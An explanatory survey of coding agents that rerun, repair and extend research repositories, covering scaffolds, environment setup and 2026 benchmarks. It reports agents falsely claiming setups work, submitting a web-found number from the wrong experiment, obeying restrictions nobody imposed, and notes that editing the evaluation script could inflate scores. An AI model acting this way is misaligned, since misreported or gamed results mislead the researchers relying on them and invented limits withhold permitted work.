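# Coding agents that run and modify research repositories: how they work, what their tests measure, and what they show about automated research

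## What it means for an agent to work on a research repository

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works at a computer in a loop. The model issues a command or changes a file, reads the result, and uses it to choose the next step. A research repository is the full collection of code, configuration and documentation behind a scientific paper, usually with its history of changes. A researcher can ask an agent to install and run the code, repair it, write a missing part, or get a better result than the paper reports, and can then leave the agent alone until it finishes. An agent differs from a chatbot that writes a function on request because the agent chooses its own next step. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) likewise classes a system as an autonomous research agent when the system, not a human, selects the next action.

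Much of AI research consists of running experiments, changing them and running them again, so agents that can do this could speed up AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly have agents run experiments but still judge for themselves which results to trust (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, *RECLAIM*, 2026).

### What the repository holds

Take an invented repository called leafnet. Its authors trained a small neural network to sort photographs of leaves into ten species. Their paper reports an accuracy of 91.4% on 2,000 test photographs, which means that the network named the right species for 1,828 of them. The authors put these files online:

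```
leafnet/
  README.md             what the project is and which commands to type
  requirements.txt      the packages that the code needs
  configs/main.yaml     image size, learning rate, random seed
  data.py               the data loader
  model.py              the network
  train.py              fits the network to the training photographs
  evaluate.py           computes the accuracy on the test photographs
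  checkpoints/best.pt   the trained weights
```

The files ending in .py are code. Two of them, train.py and evaluate.py, are scripts, which are programs that a user starts directly. Training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, until its answers on the training photographs improve. A checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights that lets other people skip the training. The configuration file holds settings that the authors could have chosen differently, including the random seed, a number that makes the computer repeat the same "random" choices on every run. The data loader reads photographs from the disk, resizes them and passes them to the network in batches. The dependency list, here requirements.txt, names the packages (other people's code) that leafnet uses.

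The paper's artifacts are the code, data, trained weights and anything else the authors release. The environment is what a program needs around it to run, including the operating system, the right package versions and the hardware settings. Authors rarely release the environment itself, because it is the state of their own machine, and at best they describe it. The 91.4% is the baseline, the published or supplied result that an agent has to match or beat.

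Few real repositories are as complete as this one. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) covers 380 repositories from studies that build prediction models. Of these, 80.5% had a README, but only 52.1% had one that described the code's purpose and expected outputs. In addition, 37.6% listed dependencies, 21.6% gave their version numbers, and 37.1% included data or a sample of it. About a third of the 286 repositories whose code used randomness did not set a random seed.

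### Why such code is harder to run than maintained software

Widely used software has maintainers who answer complaints, adapt the code when a package it depends on changes, and write automatic tests that fail when an edit breaks something. Research code often stops changing soon after the paper comes out. This difference shaped two early tests of coding agents. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, drew their tasks from 12 popular Python projects, because popular projects tend to be better maintained, with clearer rules for contributors and more tests. *SUPER* (2024) instead sampled the repositories of research papers. On GitHub, which hosts most such code, users can star projects they like. The research repositories had a median of 14 stars, against 12,557 for the projects in SWE-bench.

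Repositories also become harder to run as they age. Suppose leafnet's requirements.txt names a package without a version. Three years later, the installer fetches the newest release, which no longer has a function that model.py calls, and the program stops. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) reports on 39 cases from older machine learning code, of which only 13 ran well enough for the study's purposes at the first attempt. Limited repair raised that to 24. Obsolete packages, removed functions, unstated requirements and assumptions about special hardware caused much of the difficulty. The study points out that these failures do not show that the original results were wrong, because the code fails before anyone can look at the result.

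Other fields have the same problem. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic, Lau and colleagues, 2022) ran more than 9,000 published files in the statistics language R in a clean environment, and 74% stopped with an error. Researchers who study software do somewhat better. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tried to run 100 sets of artifacts from a leading software engineering conference; 40 ran, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run.

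Some faults are harder to notice than a crash because the code still runs. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,553 problems that users had reported on GitHub while trying to reproduce 1,149 recent machine learning papers, and sorted them into immediate crashes, late crashes, silent wrong numbers and silent wrong setups. Silent wrong setups made up 52 to 59% of the reports in every group of papers. In leafnet, this could be a configuration file that sets the image size to 128 pixels when the paper's experiments used 224. The code would run and evaluate.py would print 88.9%, without any sign of the wrong setting. The collection includes only papers that drew at least one complaint, and users may report only the first obstacle they hit, so these percentages don't show how many papers have such faults.

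Even with the right settings, whoever runs the code has to work out how its output became the number in the paper. *ReproBridge* (2026) lists this step alongside finding compatible packages, identifying the intended configuration and repairing the data loader. Leafnet's 91.4%, for example, could be the average of five training runs or the best of them, and anyone running the code has to guess which if the README leaves that out.

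### Four jobs

Researchers give agents four different jobs on a repository. They measure performance on each with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A good score on one job is weak evidence that an agent can do the others.

Rerunning means executing the authors' own code on their data to regenerate a result. The agent gets the whole leafnet folder and must determine the released network's accuracy. It builds an environment, finds the right command, runs evaluate.py and reads the result. It may write almost no new code. If the checkpoint is missing, the agent must first train the network. Training involves chance, so a run with another seed might reach 90.8% or 91.9% even if nothing is wrong. CORE-Bench tests rerunning on papers that come as capsules, which *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines as self-contained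 research environments that bundle code, data and software dependencies.

An agent may also have to fill in missing code. For example, it gets the paper and a copy of leafnet in which the central function of model.py is empty, and it must write that function so that the experiment runs and gives the right accuracy. The AutoExperiment benchmark, from *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025), works this way. Its makers first confirmed that each repository reproduced the paper's results, then replaced the body of one or more important functions with a line that raises an error. They also deleted the numerical results from the paper's text so that an agent could not copy them. Released repositories can also be missing code that nobody removed for a test. According to *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026), a common form of release includes the trained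 model and the code that uses it, but no training code.

To reimplement a paper, the agent writes the method's code from the paper's description alone and then runs it. PaperBench tests this on 20 machine learning papers and withholds the authors' code. For leafnet, the agent would have to write its own data loader, network, training script and evaluation, and decide any detail the paper leaves out. Suppose the paper says that the photographs were "augmented", which means that altered copies such as mirror images were added, but doesn't specify the alterations. If the agent's version reaches 89%, we can't tell from the accuracy alone whether the agent misunderstood the method or understood it and chose different alterations.

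The last job is to improve on the baseline. The agent starts with a working version of leafnet and has to raise its accuracy above 91.4% by changing the network, the training or the treatment of the photographs. Nobody knows the right answer beforehand, so the agent is judged only by its score, and the rules around scoring matter more than in the other jobs. *FML-bench* (2026) has 18 tasks of this type. Each comes with a public research codebase, the baseline's results and a list of the files that the agent may edit. In leafnet, evaluate.py would have to stay off that list, or the agent could most easily raise the accuracy by changing how the script counts. FML-bench also has the agent tune its changes on validation data and takes the final score from separate test data, which exposes changes that only fit the validation data.

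The job a reader faces with a given paper depends mostly on what its authors released. Salunkhe and colleagues used a classifier to check 687 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For 33% of them, the code, data and weights were all available, so the experiments can be rerun without training. Another 44% lacked the weights, and 13% had no code, which leaves only reimplementation. The rest had inaccessible artifacts or reported no experiments. These percentages are approximate because they come from the classifier alone. The team checked by hand only a pool of 200 papers, from which it picked the 100 in the benchmark.

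About 75% of the papers accepted at NeurIPS 2019 included code, up from 50% a year earlier, according to Facebook AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020). But *Position* shows that across five large conferences, the share of papers providing code and the share providing trained weights both fell between 2021 and 2025. If that continues, a growing share of papers will come without code, and agents will have to reimplement them.

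### How well people do the same work

Reimplementing papers is hard for people too. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) attempted to reproduce 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). Raff did not look at the authors' code, even when it was public, to keep it from influencing the attempt, and counted a paper as reproduced if at least 75% of its claims held up in the new code. The longest effort took four and a half years. Raff also wrote to some authors with questions, and reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied but only one of the 24 whose authors did not. Authors who reply may also write clearer papers, so the replies may not explain the whole difference. Still, it suggests that papers leave out much of what a reproducer needs, and an agent that has only the paper cannot ask the authors for it.

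The 63.5% comes from one patient person who chose papers out of interest, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for the field. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues, 2024) instead took 30 highly cited studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and allowed 40 hours of work for each. The team dropped eight because it couldn't get the data or hardware. It reproduced, at least in part, 86% of the studies that had shared code and data, and 33% of those that had shared only data. These percentages come from only 22 studies, but the gap is wide. Success visibly depended on how well the data was documented, but not on how well the code was. The most common problem, which came up 12 times, was an ambiguous description of how the original researchers had implemented the method or experiment.

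Having the code does not guarantee success either. *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, a post that introduced CORE-Bench, reports that experts with both code and data failed on more than a third of the papers in the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. This is worse than Gundersen's 86%, though that figure includes partial successes. These results give a sensible baseline for judging agents. An agent that reimplemented two in three of Raff's papers would do about as well as Raff did, and presumably in much less than four and a half years.

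### A short history of the tests

Tests of code-writing models began with much smaller tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced OpenAI's HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems. Each asked for a single function, and a few short test programs checked what it returned. Two benchmarks from 2023 set larger tasks. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) let agents read and write files, run code and inspect the outputs in 13 machine learning tasks, such as improving a classifier for the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection. SWE-bench, by Jimenez and colleagues, gave models a bug report or feature request and the whole project it concerned, about 3,000 files on average, and ran the project's own tests on the resulting change. *SUPER* (2024) required agents to get a stranger's neglected research code working, which neither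 earlier benchmark had done. The agents had to install the code, adapt it, often to a new dataset or model, and report the resulting numbers. The agents that researchers test in 2026 include commercial products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which programmers also use for everyday work.

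## How an agent reads a repository and acts on it

A language model takes in and produces text, but it can't open a file or run a program itself. The software around it, called a scaffold or, in many papers, a harness, gives the model instructions and tools, runs the commands it writes, returns the output to it, and enforces limits on time or cost. A scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, and a model together form an agent.

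### The loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's Codex CLI works. Without the details, the loop looks like this:

```
history = instructions + tool descriptions + current folder + task

repeat until the step, time or cost limit:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply is a message to the user:
        return it and stop
    output = run(reply.command)
    history = history + reply + output
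    if history is nearly too long:
        history = shorten(history)
```

Suppose a researcher asks for the accuracy of leafnet's released network. The history starts with the instructions, a description of each tool, the name of the current folder and the researcher's request. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) describes one scaffold, Goose, that also inserts a list of the files. If the history has no such list, the model can get one with its first command.

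The model then issues a command to read README.md, and the scaffold adds the file's text to the history. Next the model issues one to run evaluate.py. If the script stops because a package is missing, the error message goes into the history too, and on the next pass the model can install the package and rerun the script. Once the script prints 91.4%, the model writes an ordinary message with the answer and no command, and the loop ends. The history is the model's only memory between passes. To find out how an agent reached its answer, researchers read the trajectory, the full record of the run's commands, outputs and reasoning.

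A run can also hit a limit when the work is almost done. In one test by Nadgir and colleagues, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, worked out why a program kept crashing, fixed it and computed the right number, but its 45 minutes ran out before it submitted the answer.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source scaffolds. Seven use a loop like this one as their main structure. Others follow fixed stages or explore several candidate fixes as branches of a tree, and most combine more than one method. The scaffolds give the model between 0 and 37 tools. Every scaffold that lets the model act on its own provides ways to read, search, edit and execute code, though a single command-line tool can cover all four. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) counts 43 tools in Claude Code and one in mini-SWE-agent, a research scaffold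 of about 100 lines.

### Finding the right code

An agent could read all of leafnet's files, but larger projects have thousands, so it has to choose which to open. It can usually list folders and read the README, search for a piece of text, or start from the script that produces the result and follow its imports, the lines that load code from other files. If evaluate.py imports only data.py and model.py, the agent can skip train.py.

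Text search is fast, but it finds only text that matches the query. Suppose evaluate.py prints 88.9% and the agent suspects the image size is wrong. A search for "image_size" returns every line containing it, including the wrong setting in configs/main.yaml. If data.py calls the same quantity "res", the search misses it, and the agent has to trace the setting from one file to the other. *CodeScout* (2026) instructs its agent to search rather than guess where files are, to check a file's length before opening it, and to read large files 100 lines at a time.

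The eleven main scaffolds that Barbaste and colleagues examined find code with text search, file-name patterns and programs that parse code. None uses the more elaborate method of searching by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage.

Sepidband, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map of the code helps an agent find its way around a repository in *How Should Agents See Code?*. They ran Claude Code with a small model, Haiku 4.5, and first had it find the file responsible for a bug in the Linux kernel. With its ordinary tools, the agent made about 8 file reads, 6 text searches and 10 shell calls per bug, and its ten guesses included the right file 72% of the time. The team then let it query maps of relations in the code, such as which function calls which and which file imports which. With a map that combined all these relations, its guesses included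 the right file 83% of the time and it used 39% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but it took longer.

The advantage mostly disappeared when the agent also had to repair the code. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, the maps cut token use by 17 to 26%, but the agent solved 44 to 51% of tasks with them and 49% without. When the agent failed with a map but succeeded without one, it had most often found the right files and then written a wrong fix.

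A call map can also mislead an agent. In one case, a WiFi card hung when the computer went to sleep. The faulty driver loaded its firmware by a route missing from the map, so the map led the agent to neighbouring files, while plain keyword search ranked the right file first. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) instead writes each function's callers and callees into the code as comments, where an ordinary text search will find them. In *CODESTRUCT* (2026), the reading tool first returns an outline of a large file, then the full text of a single function on request.

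### Changing files

An agent can correct leafnet's image size by sending a patch, which gives the old line and its replacement, or by rewriting the whole file. A patch is short, but it fails if the old text doesn't match the file exactly, and then the agent has to reread the file and try again. A full rewrite can always be applied, but it uses more tokens, and the model may miscopy a line that should have stayed the same. Models differ in which format they handle well. The scaffold Aider has thirteen formats and picks one to suit the model.

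The editing tool may hardly matter for strong models. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Opus 5 in Claude Code on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. Removing the file-editing tools changed the number of tasks solved by at most one, as did removing the shell while keeping the editing tools.

Testing after an edit appears to matter more. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), runs in which the agent tested its code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of success. This held for all three models after controlling for scaffold, programming language and run length. Easier tasks may also be easier to test, so some of this difference may come from the tasks.

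### Keeping track of a long run

The history grows with every step, and the scaffold sends all of it to the model each time. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, the history after 100 steps holds 100,000 tokens, but the model has processed 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 100,000 tokens in total, or about 5 million. Providers reduce the computation by caching, which means reusing earlier work for any beginning that has not changed since the previous call. Codex CLI therefore adds to the end of the history and leaves the earlier text unchanged where possible. The scaffold also resends a fixed opening of instructions and tool descriptions at every step. Liu and Han measured this opening at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in the open-source scaffold OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

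Every model also has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call. Mini-SWE-agent does nothing to keep the history within this limit. When Liu and Han ran it with the model Qwen3.8-27B on the 45 hard tasks, 11 attempts ended because the history no longer fit. Most of these attempts were on tasks that the model also failed in the other two scaffolds, so the overflow probably prevented few successes.

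The usual remedy is compaction. When the history passes a set length, Codex CLI replaces it with a much shorter version. Originally the model wrote this version as a summary, but OpenAI's servers now return a compressed one that only the model can use. Either method can lose details. For example, if the agent finds that a newer image package changes leafnet's accuracy, but the summary records only that the environment works, the agent may later install that package again.

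Written notes are one protection against this. Codex adds another for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes from one context window to the next, and the earlier windows remain searchable. The agent could then look up the exact output of the failed leafnet run even if its notes omit it, provided the model recognises that there is something to look up. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default within weeks.

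### Sub-agents

A sub-agent is another run of the loop, which the main agent starts for one part of the job. It has its own history and returns only a report. In leafnet, one sub-agent could look for every place where the code resizes photographs while another installs the packages. The main agent's history would then gain two short reports but none of the file contents or installation messages. However, if the first sub-agent overlooks data.py, the main agent may have no way to notice. Support for sub-agents varies widely between scaffolds. Aider has none, while sub-agents in Claude Code can start their own.

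Nadgir and colleagues varied the number of sub-agents on the 39 rerunning tasks of CORE-Bench v1.1, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort in Codex CLI. It scored 94.9% without sub-agents, and 94.9%, 97.4%, 92.3% and 97.4% with at most one, three, six and nine running at once. These scores range from 36 to 38 tasks solved. On 19 further tasks, mostly from other fields, it scored 89.5% without sub-agents and 84.2% with a limit of either six or nine. Neither set shows a clear benefit from sub-agents. Rerunning one paper may offer little work to divide, because most steps need the result of the previous one. Sub-agents might help more when an agent tries many separate changes to a method.

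### Separating the model from the scaffold

In the same study (June 2026), Nadgir and colleagues ran each of three models in three scaffolds: OpenCode, CORE-Agent (an open-source research scaffold), and its maker's own scaffold.

| Model | Maker's own scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (Codex CLI) | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 100% |
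| Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (Claude Code) | 82.1% | 82.1% |

GPT-5.4 ran at medium reasoning effort in Codex CLI and CORE-Agent but at high effort in OpenCode. The two Opus models' reasoning settings also varied between scaffolds.

CORE-Agent is the worst of the three scaffolds by a wide margin when it runs GPT-5.4, but the best when it runs Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 was clearly able to do most of the 19 tasks it failed in CORE-Agent, since it solved 17 of them in Codex CLI at the same reasoning effort. It solved no task in CORE-Agent that it failed in Codex CLI. One of the 17 tasks was to report which study group had the highest median on a heart measurement. In CORE-Agent, the agent's search stopped one folder level short of the script, and after eight messages it took a group name from an unrelated notebook. In Codex CLI, it worked for 56 messages, redirected the script's file paths and ran it.

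The scaffold also affected how often the same model read its answers from figures. Research code often saves results as a figure, so an agent can get a number either from the program's text output or by looking at the figure. GPT-5.4 read answers from figures in 1% of runs in Codex CLI and 56% in CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 did so in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent, and Opus 4.6 in 3% and 31%. When agents read a figure after the code had run cleanly, they were right 93% of the time. When they did so because they had abandoned the original code or given up, they were right only about half the time.

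Nadgir and colleagues attribute CORE-Agent's lower accuracy largely to these fallbacks, but their own classification of failures only partly supports this. It lists a fallback to a figure or the web as the root cause of 5 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures, and a wrong metric or computation as the root cause of 14. Agents in CORE-Agent also more often rewrote the original code when a small repair would have been enough. Opus 4.6 solved every task there despite reading nearly a third of its answers off figures, so reading from figures does limited harm when the code has run properly first.

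Two scaffolds can also earn the same score by solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but it solved 12 of the 39 tasks in only one of the two. Across the three models, failures in OpenCode came mostly from timeouts, packages that would not install, and agents that gave up without an answer. For both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, each task was solved by at least one scaffold, but a user couldn't count on getting 100% because nobody knows beforehand which scaffold will succeed on which task.

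Different time limits make the results in the table harder to compare. CORE-Agent had five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. The extra time makes GPT-5.4's result in CORE-Agent look even worse, but it may explain some of Opus 4.6's lead there, since five of the seven failures in Claude Code across both Opus models were timeouts. The version of a scaffold can also matter. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in one version of Codex CLI than in a later one.

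Larger comparisons on ordinary software give no stable ranking either. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Each scaffold scored highest with two of the models, and the seventh produced a tie. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It probably trailed with Qwen3.8-27B because it does not resume a reply that hits the length limit, which ended 34 of its attempts with that model. *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests whether agents obey constraints while they code, reports a similar reversal. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% in OpenCode and 30.8% in another scaffold, Cline, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher in Cline than in OpenCode.

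The scaffold's effect on cost is even less predictable. Vats and Golev found that success rates across three scaffolds were within 8 points of each other, but one scaffold used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. In Liu and Han's runs, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10% more with Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

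Liu and Han also reran the same pairs of model and scaffold with nothing changed, a check that most comparisons omit. At the median, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the 45 hard tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. With that much chance variation, a test of 45 tasks detects a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. CORE-Bench v1.1 has 39 tasks, and most of the gaps between scaffolds in the table are 13 points or less, so they could easily be due to chance. The 44-point gap between GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI and GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent is far too large for that. Mature scaffolds seem to be roughly interchangeable on average, but a poor match between model and scaffold can make a capable model look weak.

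## Building an environment in which the code runs

To measure leafnet's accuracy, an agent has to run evaluate.py, which needs an environment close enough to the one on the authors' machine. Nadgir and colleagues counted 122 obstacles that delayed the agent or forced a workaround in 25 sessions in which researchers reproduced published results with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Most of the obstacles (74) occurred during setup, while 40 occurred in running the code and 8 in extracting or reporting the result.

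### Why old code fails on a new machine

One cause is that leafnet lists some packages without a version. For example, if data.py uses the name np.float, it stops with an error under any recent release of NumPy, a package for arrays of numbers, because version 1.24 removed that name. Installing an older NumPy fixes this unless there is a version conflict, meaning that another package on the list needs a newer NumPy.

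A requirements.txt file lists only Python packages, but many Python and R packages also need libraries that the operating system has to supply. In one task that Nadgir and colleagues describe, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code couldn't compile R's curl package because the machine lacked the development files for the curl library.

Code that runs on a graphics card needs several layers of software, and each has to be compatible with the next. The card needs a driver, and the driver has to support the installed version of CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on its cards. PyTorch, the package in which researchers write most neural networks, comes in separate builds for different CUDA versions and for machines with no graphics card. If the repository includes its own extension in C++ or CUDA, that has to match the PyTorch build. A mismatch can go unnoticed at first. An agent that installs the build without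 graphics support sees no error until the code tries to use the card, and an old build may lack instructions for a card released later.

Hard-coded paths are simpler. A script that reads photographs from /home/anna/leaves works on Anna's computer and nowhere else.

### From the list of packages to a working run

The agent starts with the project's stated requirements, usually in the README and requirements.txt. If the project has continuous-integration scripts, which build and test the software automatically after each change, they are often a better source because their commands have to work. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) describes a setup agent that got 44 repositories running with all its sources, 33 with only these scripts, and 15 with only text files. A small research project like leafnet probably has no such scripts, so the agent has to rely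 on the README and requirements.txt.

The agent next chooses an interpreter, the program that executes the code, and this choice limits the later ones. NumPy 1.23 still has np.float, but it has no ready-made build for Python 3.12, so an agent that starts with a recent Python can't easily install it. RepoLaunch, one of the setup agents that *EnvPilot* (2026) uses for comparison, uses the project's configuration files to pick its starting system. In one session of the study by Nadgir and colleagues, the researcher noted that the agent would have saved over half an hour by using the version of R given in the README. Software versions can also change the result without causing a crash. One CORE-Bench task gave a different answer under Python 3.12 and newer libraries than under the original Python 3.6.

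An agent can try to install every package on the list or only those the requested result needs. Another CORE-Bench task required a result from a figure, and the repository also used bsts, an R package that the figure didn't need. Opus 4.6 in OpenCode tried to compile a dependency of bsts and ran out of time. In Claude Code, the same model traced the figure to two scripts, ran only those, and finished.

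An agent also has to make sure that the system uses the software it installs. *You Name It, I Run It* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2024) introduces ExecutionAgent, which sets up software projects and runs their tests. ExecutionAgent often installed a new version of a compiler without making it the default, so when it checked the version, it saw the old one and installed the new one again.

The agent then runs the smallest piece of the real program. For leafnet, this could be evaluate.py on ten photographs. Checking that PyTorch imports is quicker, but it would not reveal the fault in data.py.

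When a command fails, the agent can read the logs and files, change the command, or try again. In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared these reactions across 51 setup tasks. In successful runs, agents investigated the problem or changed the command after 52.9% of failed commands, compared with 36.3% in unsuccessful runs, where they more often waited or retried. Better habits don't explain the whole difference, because hard tasks may produce both retries and failures, and the count of retries includes commands that were merely slow.

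The agent can fix the np.float error by installing NumPy 1.23 or by replacing np.float in data.py with float, which means the same thing. Other repairs take more code. SILT, a data storage system from 2011, relies on parts of a library that later versions removed. GPT-5.3-Codex got SILT running by changing eight files and adding a 52-line file that translated the old calls into modern ones. GPT-5.4-Mini replaced only names and file locations, then stopped and reported partial success.

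After each repair the agent runs the program again, because the next error usually appears only once the previous one is fixed. ExecutionAgent, with GPT-4o-mini, ran the tests of 33 out of 50 projects when it could work this way, but only 5 when it had to write a single installation script without seeing the results of running it.

### A crash caused by a long folder name

One task in the study by Nadgir and colleagues was to rerun a PyTorch classifier and report its AUC, a measure of how well it separates two classes. PyTorch can load data with several worker processes, and this program was set to use 16. The workers communicate through sockets, and Linux limits a socket's file path to 108 bytes. The program crashed because the test had put the code in folders nested so deeply that the path exceeded this limit. Even an exact list of package versions would not have prevented the crash.

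GPT-5.4 hit the crash in both Codex CLI and OpenCode, traced it to the path length, and set the number of data-loading workers to zero. The main process then loads the data itself, which can be slower but needs no sockets. Opus 4.6 made the same change in three scaffolds, in one of them before the crash had occurred. Four of these five runs submitted the correct AUC, and the fifth ran out of time before doing so.

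The sixth run, GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, never reached the crash. The links to its data pointed to a folder that didn't exist, so its input folder was empty. The agent searched the web for the paper's results and submitted an AUC from a different experimental condition. It could have replaced the links, as Opus 4.6 did when it found broken links while running in CORE-Agent.

### Fixes and rewrites

Setting the workers to zero is a targeted fix, in which the agent finds the cause of an error and changes as little as possible. An agent can also abandon the original code and write its own version. Nadgir and colleagues found that targeted fixes led to the right answer in 95.2% of 269 cases (13 failures) and rewrites in 67.8% of 59 (19 failures).

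Rewriting an analysis may introduce errors. When Opus 4.5 couldn't compile R's curl package, it wrote its own version of the analysis, prepared the data differently from the original, and got the wrong number. But we can't conclude from the percentages alone that rewriting causes failure, because the agents chose when to rewrite. If they do so only after small fixes have failed, rewrites will be more common on the hardest tasks.

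The team partly addressed this by looking only at the 26 tasks on which agents had tried both approaches. The gap hardly changed, at 96% against 68%, so task difficulty probably isn't the main explanation. Differences between agents could still explain it. Runs in Codex CLI used targeted fixes 82% of the time, compared with 49% for runs in CORE-Agent. A model poorly matched to its scaffold, such as GPT-5.4 in CORE-Agent, might rewrite more and also fail more for unrelated reasons. A cleaner experiment would stop agents at the same error and randomly assign them to fix or rewrite.

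### How often agents succeed

Published success rates vary widely, partly because the definition of a working environment differs between tests. *EnvBench* (2025) checks 329 Python repositories for missing imports without running the code, and checks whether 665 repositories in Java and related languages compile. The best method it tested set up 6.69% of the Python repositories and 29.47% of the others.

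ExecutionAgent had to do more, since it had to run each project's tests. Before starting, it asked a model for general installation advice, read any continuous-integration scripts, and searched the web. It then had three attempts of up to 40 commands each, and carried lessons from one attempt to the next. It ran the tests of 33 out of 50 projects, but only 8 without the preparation. Bouzenia and Pradel report an average of 74 minutes and $0.16 in model fees per project. However, they chose popular, actively maintained projects with a median of about 45,000 stars, so their results are weak evidence of how well the agent would handle neglected research code.

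*SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) contains 93 tasks in which an agent starts on a bare Linux system and passes if a fixed command succeeds at the end. Agents in the open-source scaffold OpenHands passed 38.9 to 57.4% of the tasks that involved setting up a repository. Some left out development tools or obeyed restrictions that nobody had imposed. Others made changes that didn't persist, so a person who took over would not have had the agent's working environment. An efficient human would not have needed 38 to 89% of the agents' actions.

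Neither test concentrates on the graphics-card problems of AI research. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchEnvBench*, a different team from the one behind DeployBench, collected 44 AI research repositories created since January 2024. Each agent got a container, an isolated Linux system, with two graphics cards and their drivers but no PyTorch. It could add files but not change the authors' code. Hidden checks then tested the environment in stages, and the team compared the results with the agent's own report. The results from March 2026 leave out repositories to which a check didn't apply:

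| Check | GPT-5.1-Codex (Codex) | GLM-4.7 (Claude Code) | Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | DeepSeek-V3.1-Nex-N1 (NexAU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code runs without a graphics card | 17 of 29 | 16 of 29 | 15 of 29 | 16 of 29 |
| Installed software can reach the card | 35 of 44 | 40 of 44 | 41 of 44 | 41 of 44 |
| Code runs on one card | 19 of 43 | 21 of 43 | 18 of 43 | 21 of 43 |
| Code runs on several cards | 11 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
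| False claims that something works | 4 | 17 | 20 | 14 |

All four agents usually got the GPU working, but the repository's own code then ran on it less than half the time. The agents differed by at most three repositories on this second check, too few to rank them. Much of the trouble came from extensions that must be compiled for the exact PyTorch build. In Sapiens, a repository from Facebook's research group, the package mmcv imported normally but was missing a compiled part that the training code needed. Two agents each spent over ten minutes on Sapiens and built environments of more than 11 gigabytes, but failed because that part was missing.

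Other repositories failed to run because a minor tool was missing, such as one that logs training progress. A person might delete the line that loads it, but the rules forbade that, so the scores may understate what agents can do when they are free to edit the code. GPT-5.1-Codex made few false claims, but Wang and colleagues found that it often left uncertain entries blank, which avoids false claims without improving the environment.

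DeployBench (June 2026) gives agents only a paper, its repository and a fresh cloud machine without even a graphics driver, and allows them 10 to 60 minutes. The papers date from 2008 to 2025, and a few tasks require building a custom Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A hidden program then tests the setup by running a short version of one of the paper's experiments. Wang and colleagues wrote a setup script for every task and confirmed that it passes, so all 51 can be solved. In OpenHands, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 26 tasks (51.0%), DeepSeek-V4-Pro 24, Gemini-3.1-Pro 14, Grok-4.20 six and GPT-5.4-Mini four. Nineteen tasks were not solved by any model.

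In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent stopped on its own, and in 60 of those it reported success. One of these 60 was the task for AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models by training a small number of parameters. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the method's own package, tried it on a toy model, and said the setup was complete. The paper's experiment crashed immediately because it needed another package, which the toy test didn't use. The instructions had asked for "a simple test", so their wording may have contributed as much as the agents' judgement to some of these early stops. A generic search for missing packages, crashes and compilation errors missed 54.7% of all failures, which only the check specific to the paper caught.

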